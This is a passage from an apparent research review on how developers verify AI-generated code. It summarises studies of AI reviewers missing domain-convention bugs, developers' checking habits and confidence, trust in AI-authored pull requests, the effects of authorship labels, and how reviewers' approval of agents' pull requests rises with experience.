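The rule ignores the loss from rejecting good code, and it treats the whole of *L* as saved once the check finds an error, although somebody still has to fix the error. The formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes that repair work by having the worker redo the task by hand. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) has a rule of much the same form for chains of agents, but compares each level of checking with the one below it. By that comparison, for the expert at an error rate of 5%, a second look that raised detection from 80% to 90% would save 0.1 hours, so it would be worthwhile only if it took less than six minutes.

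A single value of *c* can mislead as well, because the effort of checking varies widely between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that this effort may limit the use of AI more than the error rate does. Checking a figure copied from a form takes far less work than producing it, but checking a judgement can take nearly as much as making it.

### Rules that cannot be read off the code

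The fuel reserve is a domain convention, a rule of the field the code serves that a reader can't work out from the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested whether AI reviewers notice when code breaks such rules. He planted one bug in each of a handful of Python functions and had each reviewer examine each function five times, without a specification to check it against.

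Claude found all of the textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one page count, in every run. It caught only some of the violations of domain conventions. It always noticed that a tax function applied one flat rate instead of brackets. It never noticed that another function interpolated linearly between interest rates, where the market convention is to interpolate their logarithms. (Halfway between 2% and 4%, linear interpolation gives 3% and logarithmic interpolation gives about 2.83%.) In all five runs, it raised a concern about whether the data was sorted but called the interpolation function correct.

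Zietsman then gave five other functions to four tools. The table shows how many of the five runs found the bug.

| Violated convention | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Codes allowed as a main medical diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
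| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under published medical coding guidelines, a code for the external cause of an injury cannot be the principal diagnosis, but none of the four tools applied this rule in any of 20 runs. Claude not only missed the bug in the fuel reserve function but also stated the swapped values as the official rule in every run. A majority vote among the four tools would have approved that function by three to one.

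Zietsman, an independent researcher, ran these small experiments alone and calls the results directional. Each used five functions, with bugs he chose to test his hypothesis. Repeated runs measure only how consistently a tool handles the same bug, so the 0 out of 20 result covers a single rule. Two of the four tools run on Anthropic models. Every function was faulty, so the results don't show how often the reviewers would have objected to correct code.

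Zietsman also reports a confound in the interest-rate experiment. In the first run, the comments describing each function stated the convention, so Claude could compare the code with them. He replaced the comments with neutral ones and started again. The reviewers picked up other hints too. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five runs when the code contained an unused import, but in only two after Zietsman removed it. The detection rates are therefore sensitive to small hints, but the confound supports the argument in one respect, because a convention written beside the code gives a reviewer something to compare the code with.

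Zietsman wrote automated checks from the conventions, and they caught every planted bug. But he already knew where the bugs were, so this shows little about how well such checks work in general. An experiment on network operations has the same weakness. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers accepted all 24 records that the researchers had altered, while a rule-based checker rejected them all. But the researchers had built the checker to detect exactly the four kinds of alteration they made.

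The same tool found one planted violation every time and another never, so an average detection rate would give a user little information. Someone who doesn't know the fuel rule can't tell which of the two they are looking at.

### Knowing the field and still missing the flaw

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether knowing the field is enough to check the code. Ten marketing and sales professionals, who used marketing data in their work but had no professional experience of programming or data science, reviewed eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. Llama 3.1 70B had written and run the code, and the participants saw a plain-language account of its methods and results.

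The conditions encouraged scepticism. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. The participants first had to restate the method in their own words. The top three earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

Participants found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Many of the missed flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. In another, the AI looked for the causes of sudden sales peaks without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although a marketer would know that holidays can affect sales.

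The participants did find some flaws. About 41% of these needed neither technical nor marketing expertise, and 72% involved technical content (the categories overlap). But some of their criticisms were mistaken. One participant objected that a model should be tested on more data than it is trained on, when the usual practice is the reverse.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more professionals and showed them the AI's method as separate steps. In half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the untested prices, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. On other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help, even when they were unrelated to the flaw. The groups were too small to show which layout is better.

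Virk and Liu conclude that the difficulty is in applying knowledge to an unfamiliar technical setting. The marketers knew about holidays, but nothing in a description of the AI's statistical method prompted them to ask whether it had included any. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a person needs both knowledge of the field and the ability to connect it to the particular piece of work to have a high *d*. A fluent account of the method draws attention to what the AI did rather than what it left out, and the participants did notice explicit mistakes more often than omissions.

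The study used a fictional company, and people may notice more in their own company's data. However, the researchers had corrected the explanations by hand to match the code, whereas ordinary users have no guarantee that the explanations they get will match.

Lack of knowledge still does harm. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who didn't know enough about the domain to recognise wrong output. They committed code that seemed to work and discovered the errors when it ran. Independent knowledge is therefore necessary for catching a misunderstanding, but not sufficient.

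### What if the model knows more than its user?

A leading model may know more about diagnosis codes than a developer at a hospital does, which gives some reason to think the developer's check would only add noise. In the fuel example, Gemini knew a rule that most programmers don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers, includes comments from several experts impressed by problems the AI had found in the papers' code. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code at all. However, some of these experts had not gone through the code themselves, and one had used Claude Code to check the AI's claims.

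The user doesn't have to know more than the model, because independent knowledge can come from a written source. The hospital developer can open the coding guidelines, and can even let the model point to the relevant page. A model that knows the field well makes this faster, because confirming a claim against a rulebook takes less time than finding the rule. Confirming it still matters, because the model stated the wrong fuel rule as confidently as it would have stated the right one.

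Some knowledge is also unavailable to any model, however capable, unless somebody supplies it. For example, a company's unpublished refund policy is not in the training data, and neither is what one customer meant by "active".

Better models can still share mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that models that wrote more bug-exposing tests from fixed code also tended to write more bug-endorsing tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.90, or 0.72 when measured as shares of all tests written). Models that followed the code they saw more closely also reproduced its errors more faithfully. These models were from 2025, and the newest may differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they answered multiple-choice questions wrongly.

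The objection holds where errors are rare and do little harm. If a model gets a type of task right 99 times in 100 and a mistake wastes an hour, a check that finds every error is worth doing only if it takes less than 36 seconds.

### People are wrong too

Human knowledge can also be wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged model-generated statements about what a piece of code does. They correctly judged 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Written specifications can be wrong too, and Zietsman points out that an automated check then confirms the wrong thing.

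People also make the same mistakes as one another. In the experiment that the missile-interception program comes from (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version without communicating. Their programs also failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to an ambiguity in the specification that a careful human reader could have interpreted the same way.

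So even a human source may not be independent of the assistant's error. A developer who learned pandas before version 2.0 may approve the outdated line for tidying names, because the developer and the model learned from the same old documentation. Running the line on a name with two spaces in it would reveal the mistake.

But an independent check can be useful without always being right. The separate check in the calculation above missed a fifth of the errors and still let through far fewer than the check with the shared misunderstanding. A check's usefulness depends on how often it is wrong in the same place as the code, and people may have an advantage over models here. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to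 0.3. This evidence is only suggestive, because forecasting differs from programming and the people and the models answered different questions.

When a developer's outdated belief conflicts with correct code, the developer objects and the team loses a few minutes looking up the rule. But nobody has a reason to look it up when the code and its test contain the same misunderstanding, because the test passes.

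## How do developers decide what to check?

The rule for when checking is worthwhile requires numbers that developers don't have, such as the chance that a suggestion is wrong. In interviews and surveys, developers say they rely on rougher cues: how the tool has performed before, how much a mistake would matter, how familiar the task is, and who or what wrote the code. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, so it may differ from what researchers see when they watch developers review code.

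### Past performance and stakes

Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 software engineers at a large technology company in July and August 2022. All had used GitHub Copilot, which was then an inline completion tool. For a week before the interviews, the engineers noted moments when the tool had pleased, disappointed or surprised them, so the interviews covered specific pieces of code as well as general opinions.

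The researchers sorted the engineers' reasons for trusting a tool into three categories from earlier research on trust: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is how well the tool performs, which the engineers judged largely by practical benefits such as time saved. One engineer trusted Copilot even though its code might not compile, because they could always adjust it. Integrity is whether the tool works in an acceptable way, such as in how it handles private or copyrighted code. Benevolence is whether the tool serves the developer's own goals. Copilot lost trust on this count when its suggestions got in the way of people who already knew what they wanted to write.

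These three help a developer decide whether to use a tool, but they help much less in deciding which suggestions to check. A developer can be satisfied about privacy and still not know whether a date function is right, and a tool that saves time on average can still make an occasional serious mistake. The engineers judged particular pieces of code by the stakes and the complexity of the task. One would trust Copilot for a proof of concept but not in production. Another trusted it with small, standard tasks that involved little logic, and a third did not trust it to meet accessibility requirements. Stakes and complexity are sensible criteria because they correspond roughly to how much harm an undetected error would do and how likely one is.

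The engineers estimated how likely Copilot was to get something right mostly from their own experience. One said that after seeing Copilot do something ten times, they were fairly sure it would do it the eleventh time. Another tried to break the tool at the start to find its limits. Trying to break it is more informative, because a run of apparent successes may include errors the developer didn't notice.

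Bad experiences affected developers' trust more than good ones. An engineer who found Copilot's first multi-line suggestions unhelpful decided to stop reading them, and said it took three good recommendations to build trust but only one bad one to lose it. Such caution may be reasonable where mistakes have serious consequences, but developers who stop reading a kind of suggestion can't find out whether it has improved.

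Developers also draw on other people's experience. *It would work for me too* (2022), by the same four researchers, reports interviews with 17 developers who read or posted about code generation tools in online communities. The communities collected other users' experiences with the tools and produced signals that developers could use to evaluate them. Such accounts come from outside the assistant and can correct one person's impression from a few tasks. They help less with judging a particular suggestion, because another developer's success is a good guide only if the two tasks are alike.

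Both studies are small and concern older tools, so they are better evidence of what kinds of cues developers use than of how much developers trust today's assistants.

### Familiar and unfamiliar work

*Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2023), another early study of Copilot, distinguished two modes of use. In acceleration mode, the programmer already has the code in mind and the tool completes it. In exploration mode, the programmer uses the tool to discover how to approach a problem. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the study, programmers evaluated suggestions differently in the two modes.

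The checks that Barke and her colleagues identified suggest why. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) lists them as examining the code, running it, relying on the editor's automatic analysis (a type checker, for instance), looking up documentation, and "pattern matching". A programmer who was about to type a loop over a list of orders can compare the suggested loop with the one they had in mind. But someone who has never used the library in the suggested code has nothing to compare it with, and must run it or look something up. Programmers who are exploring therefore need the slower checks, and they also have the least independent knowledge to apply to them.

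In July and August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked scientific researchers who program to describe one recent task they had used an AI tool for, and to explain how they had decided the output was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 contained enough detail to classify. The table gives the share of those 506 that mentioned each check.

| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
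| Inspecting its output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparison with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |
| Working out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
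| Comparison with another AI tool | 0.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish evidence that stays within the exchange between the person and the tool from evidence that brings in an independent point of comparison. Consulting a reference, comparing with a known result, asking another person and calculating by hand are all of the second kind. Together they appear 99 times, so at most a fifth of the accounts mention any of them. Evidence of the first kind can still involve independent knowledge, because a scientist who looks at an output may already know what it should be. Readers can't tell from a terse account such as "I got my desired result" whether the scientist had that knowledge.

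The choice of check varied with the task. Of the 100 people making plots, 56 judged the result by looking at it, and one called the plot "literally visually validated". Looking is a good way to check the colour of a bar but a weak way to check whether the code dropped some of the data before drawing the bars, since the chart may look equally tidy either way.

Accounts of debugging were the most likely to mention only running the code (31 of 88), compared with 26 of 121 for preparing data, 7 of 55 for statistical analysis and 7 of 59 for mathematical and scientific computing. When somebody asks for help with an error message, the obvious test is whether the message goes away. But a change can remove the message by altering code that was right, and O'Brien and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how often this happened.

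Some of the researchers were more careful. One ran the code on two small data files he or she had made, for which the answer was easy to determine. Another checked a few electrical current balances by hand. A third cross-checked the tool's suggestions against a forum or Stack Overflow when the error involved something unfamiliar. Surprise could also prompt a check, but only if the researcher already had an expectation about the result. One researcher read how a plotting function worked because the plot looked slightly different from what he or she expected.

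The percentages are lower bounds on what people did. O'Brien and colleagues counted only what an account stated, so they did not count someone who wrote only about looking at a plot as having run the code that produced it. They counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person mentioned something like a unit test. Most respondents worked at American universities, 40.5% were student research assistants, and 61.7% named ChatGPT as their main tool. Most were not using agents that run and test their own code, and such agents could change the pattern considerably.

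### Confidence and experience

In these accounts, neither the type nor the number of checks varied detectably with years of programming experience.

Each person rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. Confidence in working alone did rise with experience, while confidence in the tool stayed flat. Programmers with less than roughly four years of experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, and those with more tended to do the reverse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that beginners may use the tools for work they could not do alone, while experienced programmers may use them to save time on work they could. If so, the beginners were relying on the same quick checks but knew less about the work they were checking.

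The flat line for the tool may be partly an artefact of how the tasks were selected. The researchers asked about a task for which the person had chosen to use AI, and people usually don't use a tool for something they expect it to fail at.

People's confidence in their evaluation was not reliably associated with the checks they reported. Its correlation with the number of different checks was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this size. It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). People felt more confident judging plots and less confident judging bug fixes.

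The data can't separate two plausible explanations. Short written answers are a crude record of what people did, so they could have hidden a real relationship. Or trust in the tool may partly take the place of checking, so people feel sure of the result because they were already sure of the tool. Neither explanation implies that the confident people checked badly. But if a colleague says they are confident in generated code, it makes sense to ask what they compared it with.

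### Who wrote the change

A developer reviewing a colleague's pull request can consider how good that person's earlier work was and how well they know this part of the system. The reviewer has less information of this kind when an AI agent submits the code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about AI-authored and human-authored pull requests. A pull request counted as AI-authored if the respondent believed it was mainly the work of an AI system, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten of these. Comparing each person's two answers controls for how strict that person is as a reviewer in general.

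Of the 239 respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, 24.3% trusted them equally and 10.9% trusted them more. The typical drop was one point on a five-point scale, and it was similar for people with little and long reviewing experience. 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored changes. The next table compares some of their other answers.

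| Reviewers' answers | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Most often approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Most often approve because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval until a remaining doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
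| Would stop reviewing if ownership of the change is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Trace difficult logic in their heads | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Rewrite some or all of the difficult logic | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The two rows about doubt cover cases where part of the change is probably correct but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available. The most common response was to ask for a specific piece of evidence when a human wrote the change and to block approval when an AI wrote it.

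Reviewers also used different cues to decide whether to trust human-authored and AI-authored changes. For human-authored changes, they most often selected the author's track record (77.9%). For AI-authored changes, 57.5% selected the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, while 32.3% selected the reputation of the AI tool. The size of the change mattered to more reviewers when an AI had written it (57.7% against 45.0%). Half of the reviewers would ask the prompter to clarify difficult logic, while 70.9% would ask a human author.

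Reviewers reported using about three kinds of check on average, whether or not AI had written the change. When they ranked eight activities by the time they spent on them, running the code and inspecting the surrounding code ranked higher for AI-authored changes, while reading the description, assessing the design and writing feedback ranked lower. The technical reasons for stopping a review, such as weak tests or unclear intent, were about equally common in both cases.

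Like developer C's scepticism, a general suspicion of AI-authored code is not calibrated trust, and the survey can't show whether the extra caution falls on the faulty changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* warns that demanding extra checks regardless of the existing evidence could waste effort and put sound contributions at a disadvantage. Asking about AI-authored and human-written code side by side may also have encouraged respondents to report a contrast, although they could always answer that there was none. In an experiment with 385 developers, which the paper cites, an AI label had no clear effect on whether they accepted a code revision.

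### Why reasoning ranks above tests

Tests were the most common reason reviewers gave for approving human-written changes. For AI-written changes, they cited having reasoned through the critical cases themselves much more often than tests. Forty-four people switched from tests to reasoning, and six switched the other way.

This seems to conflict with the rise in the share who run or inspect tests. According to the researchers, reviewers use tests in two ways. A reviewer can use a test to investigate a change, and a failure is then informative whoever wrote the test. To approve a change solely because a test passes, the reviewer also has to know that the test covers the behaviour that matters and expects the right result.

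When a person wrote the change, the reviewer may assume that the author knew the requirement and chose the test accordingly, and can ask if in doubt. That assumption is weaker when an AI system wrote both the code and the test. The test may leave out the risky case, ignore a rule specific to the project, or repeat the code's mistake, as the fuel reserve test did. A reviewer who works through the cases independently first decides what should happen for a piston engine, then checks the code against that answer.

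The survey had no direct question about why people preferred reasoning, so this explanation relies on answers to a broader question about what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 said these changes were harder to approve. Of those, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its field, 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was not, and 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations. One wrote that "there's no author intent to appeal to". These answers fit the explanation, though fairly few people complained about the tests. The survey doesn't establish that AI-generated tests are worse than human ones.

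More reviewers said that reasoning through the cases would convince them, but fewer said they traced difficult logic in their heads, which fits less well with the other results. Perhaps they reason with the help of running code and rewriting parts of it, both of which became more common. Reasoning through every critical case may also be partly a standard that people think they should apply. Such reasoning is limited by how well the reviewer knows the critical cases and the right answers to them.

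### Time, habit and the size of the change

How much people check depends on how much code there is and how much time they have. One scientist in O'Brien and colleagues' survey admitted to reading the code less and just running it more as the work became longer and more complicated.

Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. They mainly studied technical debt, meaning shortcuts in software that make later changes harder, but they also asked about checking. Of the respondents, 55.5% said they always verified AI-generated code before using it, and 34.3% said they often did. The most common method was manual review (78.1%), followed by automated tests (46.0%), checking documentation (45.3%), writing additional tests (35.0%) and review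 by a colleague (32.8%).

Some developers trusted AI-generated code and still verified it regularly. Of the 137 respondents, 44.5% mostly or completely trusted the code without modification, 29.9% were neutral, and the rest trusted it slightly or not at all. The totals imply that at least 47 respondents both mostly or completely trusted the code and said they regularly verified it.

The wording of a question can shift such answers. In a separate question about methods, 10.2% selected "rarely validate", but only 3.6% had said they rarely or never verified the code. At least nine people therefore reported more checking in one answer than in the other.

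The figures for automated tests, 46.0% here and 2.8% among the scientists, are also hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions. Jahan and colleagues offered a list of methods and asked what people usually did before putting code into production. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to describe a single episode in their own words. When asked about their general practices, 28.7% of the same scientists said they regularly used unit tests, ten times the share who mentioned automated tests in their descriptions. A list reminds people of things they do sometimes, while people describing an episode leave out things they did but didn't think worth mentioning. Professional developers probably do test more than scientists, but these figures can't show how much more.

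Before the AI wrote anything, many of the developers interviewed limited what they would have to check, so that checking would fit into the time they had. Eleven of the 20 reviewed or refined the AI's plan first, nine restricted which files the AI could change or how much it could change, and six divided the work into smaller steps. One developer said that reviewing the results was not much trouble because they gave the AI small, specific tasks. Another had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, had still not looked at every file.

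Once they had the code, 14 of the 20 tested it and six consulted documentation or did other research. Nine asked another AI tool to cross-check it, which only two of the 506 scientists had mentioned. The difference may reflect newer tools and different habits as well as the different questions.

Developers sometimes skipped these checks or could not complete them. One survey respondent reported submitting AI-generated code without review because of a deadline. An interviewee who had built a project with unfamiliar technology could confirm that it behaved as intended but could not verify the underlying code. Jahan and colleagues did not measure how well any of the methods worked. They also recruited volunteers through social media and professional networks, so the 89.8% describes what this group said about its habits and should not be generalized to all developers.

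Surveys like these list the checks people name without explaining why they choose one over another when time is short. Määttä and colleagues designed a study to find out. Their July 2026 paper is a registered report, which sets out the methods before the results are in. By then they had collected 163 survey responses from software professionals in Finland, including 51 written answers on whether people validate AI-generated code differently from human-written code and 103 on whether their trust had changed. The paper describes the respondents' jobs and experience but gives no findings on how they evaluate code. The researchers planned to interview 20 to 50 professionals, asking "why" repeatedly to trace a practice, such as refusing to let AI review AI-generated code, to the goal or value behind it.

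## Does developers' trust match the quality of the code?

Researchers can't tell from developers' accounts of their own checking whether they accept the right code. To test calibration, a researcher needs to know whether a person accepted a piece of code and whether that same code was correct. The researcher can then calculate how often people accept correct code and how often they accept wrong code. The gap between the two rates measures how much their reliance depends on quality. Developer B in the earlier example accepted 90% of the correct code and 20% of the wrong code, a gap of 70 percentage points, while A and C had no gap.

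An overall acceptance rate hides that gap:

acceptance rate = q × P(accept | correct) + (1 − q) × P(accept | wrong)

The acceptance rate alone can't show whether developers trust the code too much or too little, because it depends on how much of the code is correct, how much of the correct code they accept, and how much of the faulty code they accept. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that projects on GitHub accepted 83.8% of the pull requests that coding agents had produced, most of them without revision. If 95% of those pull requests were sound, at least 11.2% were sound but rejected. If only 60% were sound, at least 23.8% were faulty but accepted. The rejections are also weak evidence about trust, because most had to do with the project, for instance when another developer had already made the change.

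Few studies measure both how much developers trust code and how good the code is. Some give a partial answer by showing people identical code and changing something else, such as what they are told about its author. If the judgements change, people are responding to something other than the code. If the judgements stay the same, people may be judging the code well, or equally badly in both conditions.

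### Decisions about code known to be right or wrong

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues came closest to a full test in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). They asked 385 developers to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, a specific edit offered in response to a reviewer's comment. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI.

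The researchers knew whether each revision was correct, so they could count how often developers accepted wrong revisions separately from how often they rejected correct ones. They call the first over-compliance and the second under-compliance, which correspond to overreliance and underreliance. Developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The AI label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and the effect of complexity did not clearly depend on the label.

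Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to matter because it adds mental effort and uncertainty, which may lead people to rely on rules of thumb and on whatever suggestion is in front of them. The result fits that explanation, but the developers may also have missed more errors because the code was harder to follow. Either way, the chance of finding an error (*d* in the rule for when checking is worthwhile) was lower for complex code. Finding nothing wrong with a complicated change is therefore a weaker reason to approve it than finding nothing wrong with a simple one.

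The lack of a label effect is harder to interpret. It fits poorly with the survey in which most reviewers said they trusted AI-authored pull requests less. However, it doesn't prove that labels have no effect, and accepting one edit is a smaller decision than merging a whole pull request.

The earlier experiment with 86 Python programmers also provides both facts, but for statements about code rather than the code itself. If everyone who misjudged an incorrect statement took it to be true, the programmers accepted 74% of the correct statements and 51% of the incorrect ones. This 23-point gap means their trust followed correctness, but only loosely.

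### What a label changes

Labelling code as AI-generated might affect how hard people look at it without affecting what they finally decide. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 28 students check and repair code written by a language model, and told only some of them that a model had written it. The researchers recorded the students' eye movements and actions in the code editor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. Those who knew its origin searched and verified more but had a higher workload, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* adds that some aspects of their performance improved.

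This suggests that a label can prompt useful checking, at least for short pieces of code in a lab. The participants repaired code instead of deciding whether to accept it, so the study doesn't test calibration or show whether knowing the code's origin would also have made them reject sound code. A repair task also gives people time and a reason to investigate, which may be why the label made a difference here and not in the experiment with single revisions. The effect may also fade. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label where nearly every change carries it.

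Other experiments have looked for prejudice against AI. Huang and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students code changes labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but the label referred to an automated repair tool that predates today's language models. Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The whole difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

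Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested the same idea at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally (*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, 2026). In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied the supposed author's job title (Level 1 or Principal Engineer) and a sentence in the change description saying whether the author had used AI.

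Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any rating. For the author's competence, the estimated difference was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06), which rules out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company. The author's job title did affect ratings. Engineers rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations higher, and the author's competence 0.18 higher, when a Principal Engineer had supposedly written it. They also considered the code more readable and more secure.

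A senior title can't make the code on the screen easier to read, so this part of the engineers' judgement was based on something other than the code, though a title may be a reasonable clue to how good someone's code usually is. The title's effect was small, and the two titles were far apart on the company's ladder. The title did not change how many comments people left.

Butler and colleagues planted bugs in three of the four pieces of code, but they asked engineers for ratings rather than a decision to approve or reject. They analysed how the labels affected those ratings, not how well the ratings tracked the bugs. The study can therefore detect bias caused by the labels, but it can't show whether the engineers' trust matched the code's quality. Some engineers may not have noticed the sentence about AI. Among the reviews with written feedback, 28 of the 238 labelled as AI-assisted mentioned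 AI, compared with 7 of the 236 others.

The sentence also described AI as a tool that a named engineer had used. The survey respondents who trusted AI-authored pull requests less were thinking of changes that an AI system had mostly written, where it may be unclear whether anyone understands the code. Engineers could well treat the two cases differently, which Butler and colleagues suggest as one possible reason their result differs from Huang and colleagues' result.

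### Approval rises with experience

Experiments last about an hour, but reviewers on real projects may see the same agent's work for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers change over that time. The study used public records from about seven months of 2025, covering GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). It analyzed 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more pull requests by agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

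The researchers put the reviews in order of the reviewer's experience with agents and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles.

| Reviews of agents' pull requests | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates aren't directly comparable with the higher figure of 83.8% that Watanabe and colleagues found, because Yu and colleagues counted reviews rather than pull requests. A pull request can receive several reviews before someone merges it, and more than half of the reviews they counted contained only comments, without approving the change or requesting another version.

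Approval rose unevenly from decile to decile. When the researchers instead split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% did not change.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers who have approved many changes without trouble look less carefully and approve by reflex. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to have a larger fall in comments (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers argue that if reviewers had merely learned that the agents were good, they would have approved more changes while inspecting them as thoroughly as before.

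That argument relies on a poor measure of inspection, the number of comments reviewers write. A reviewer who reads every line of a sound change may have nothing to comment on. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more and comment less, even if they were as careful as ever. Inspecting less can also be the right response to better code, because checking catches fewer errors when errors are rarer.

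The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But this includes the time the request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long the reviewer spent reading.

An invented example shows how little we can learn from the approval rate. Suppose a group of reviewers makes 1,000 decisions early on and approves 28% of the changes. Later it approves 42.4%. The increase could have any one of three causes.

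| Illustrative, per 1,000 changes | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Approval rate | Share of approved changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 260 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 28.0% | 7.1% |
| Later, if the agents improved | 416 of 800 | 8 of 200 | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Later, if the reviewers judged better | 414 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 42.4% | 2.4% |
| Later, if the reviewers grew careless | 300 of 500 | 124 of 500 | 42.4% | 29.2% |

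The approval rate is 42.4% in all three cases. When the agents improve, the reviewers approve the same share of sound changes (52%) and of faulty ones (4%) as before, and they approve more overall only because there are more sound changes. When the reviewers learn to judge better, they stop holding up sound changes. They approve more faulty changes only in the last row, where the share of approved changes that are faulty is four times what it was at the start.

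Yu and colleagues ran several further comparisons, which narrow the possible explanations but don't settle the question. In one, they looked at pull requests that people had written in the same projects. Reviewers' approval rate for these fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while their approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general, but the divergence could be due either to agents improving or to reviewers checking agents' work less carefully.

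They also looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent. Approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points, which suggests that no single agent's improvement was responsible. However, the developers of all four main agents released updates during 2025, so the agents could have improved together. (For Cursor the rate fell by 10.3 points, but on very little data.)

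In another comparison, the researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. Experience predicted approval, but the date hardly did. If improvement in the agents explained the approvals, the date should have been the main predictor. This result is the best evidence that something changed in the reviewers. However, experience and the date both increase with every review a person writes, and half of the reviewers had written 17 or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate in these data. Experience also teaches people to judge an agent's work, or to give it tasks it can do, so the effect could reflect justified learning as well as habit.

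The pull requests stayed about the same size, so smaller changes do not explain the rise in approvals. But the size of a change does not indicate whether the code is correct.

The study included only reviewers who had completed at least ten reviews, which may also have affected the results. Someone who lost faith in an agent after a few bad pull requests might stop using it before reaching ten. The reviewers who remained may have had better experiences or been more easily satisfied.

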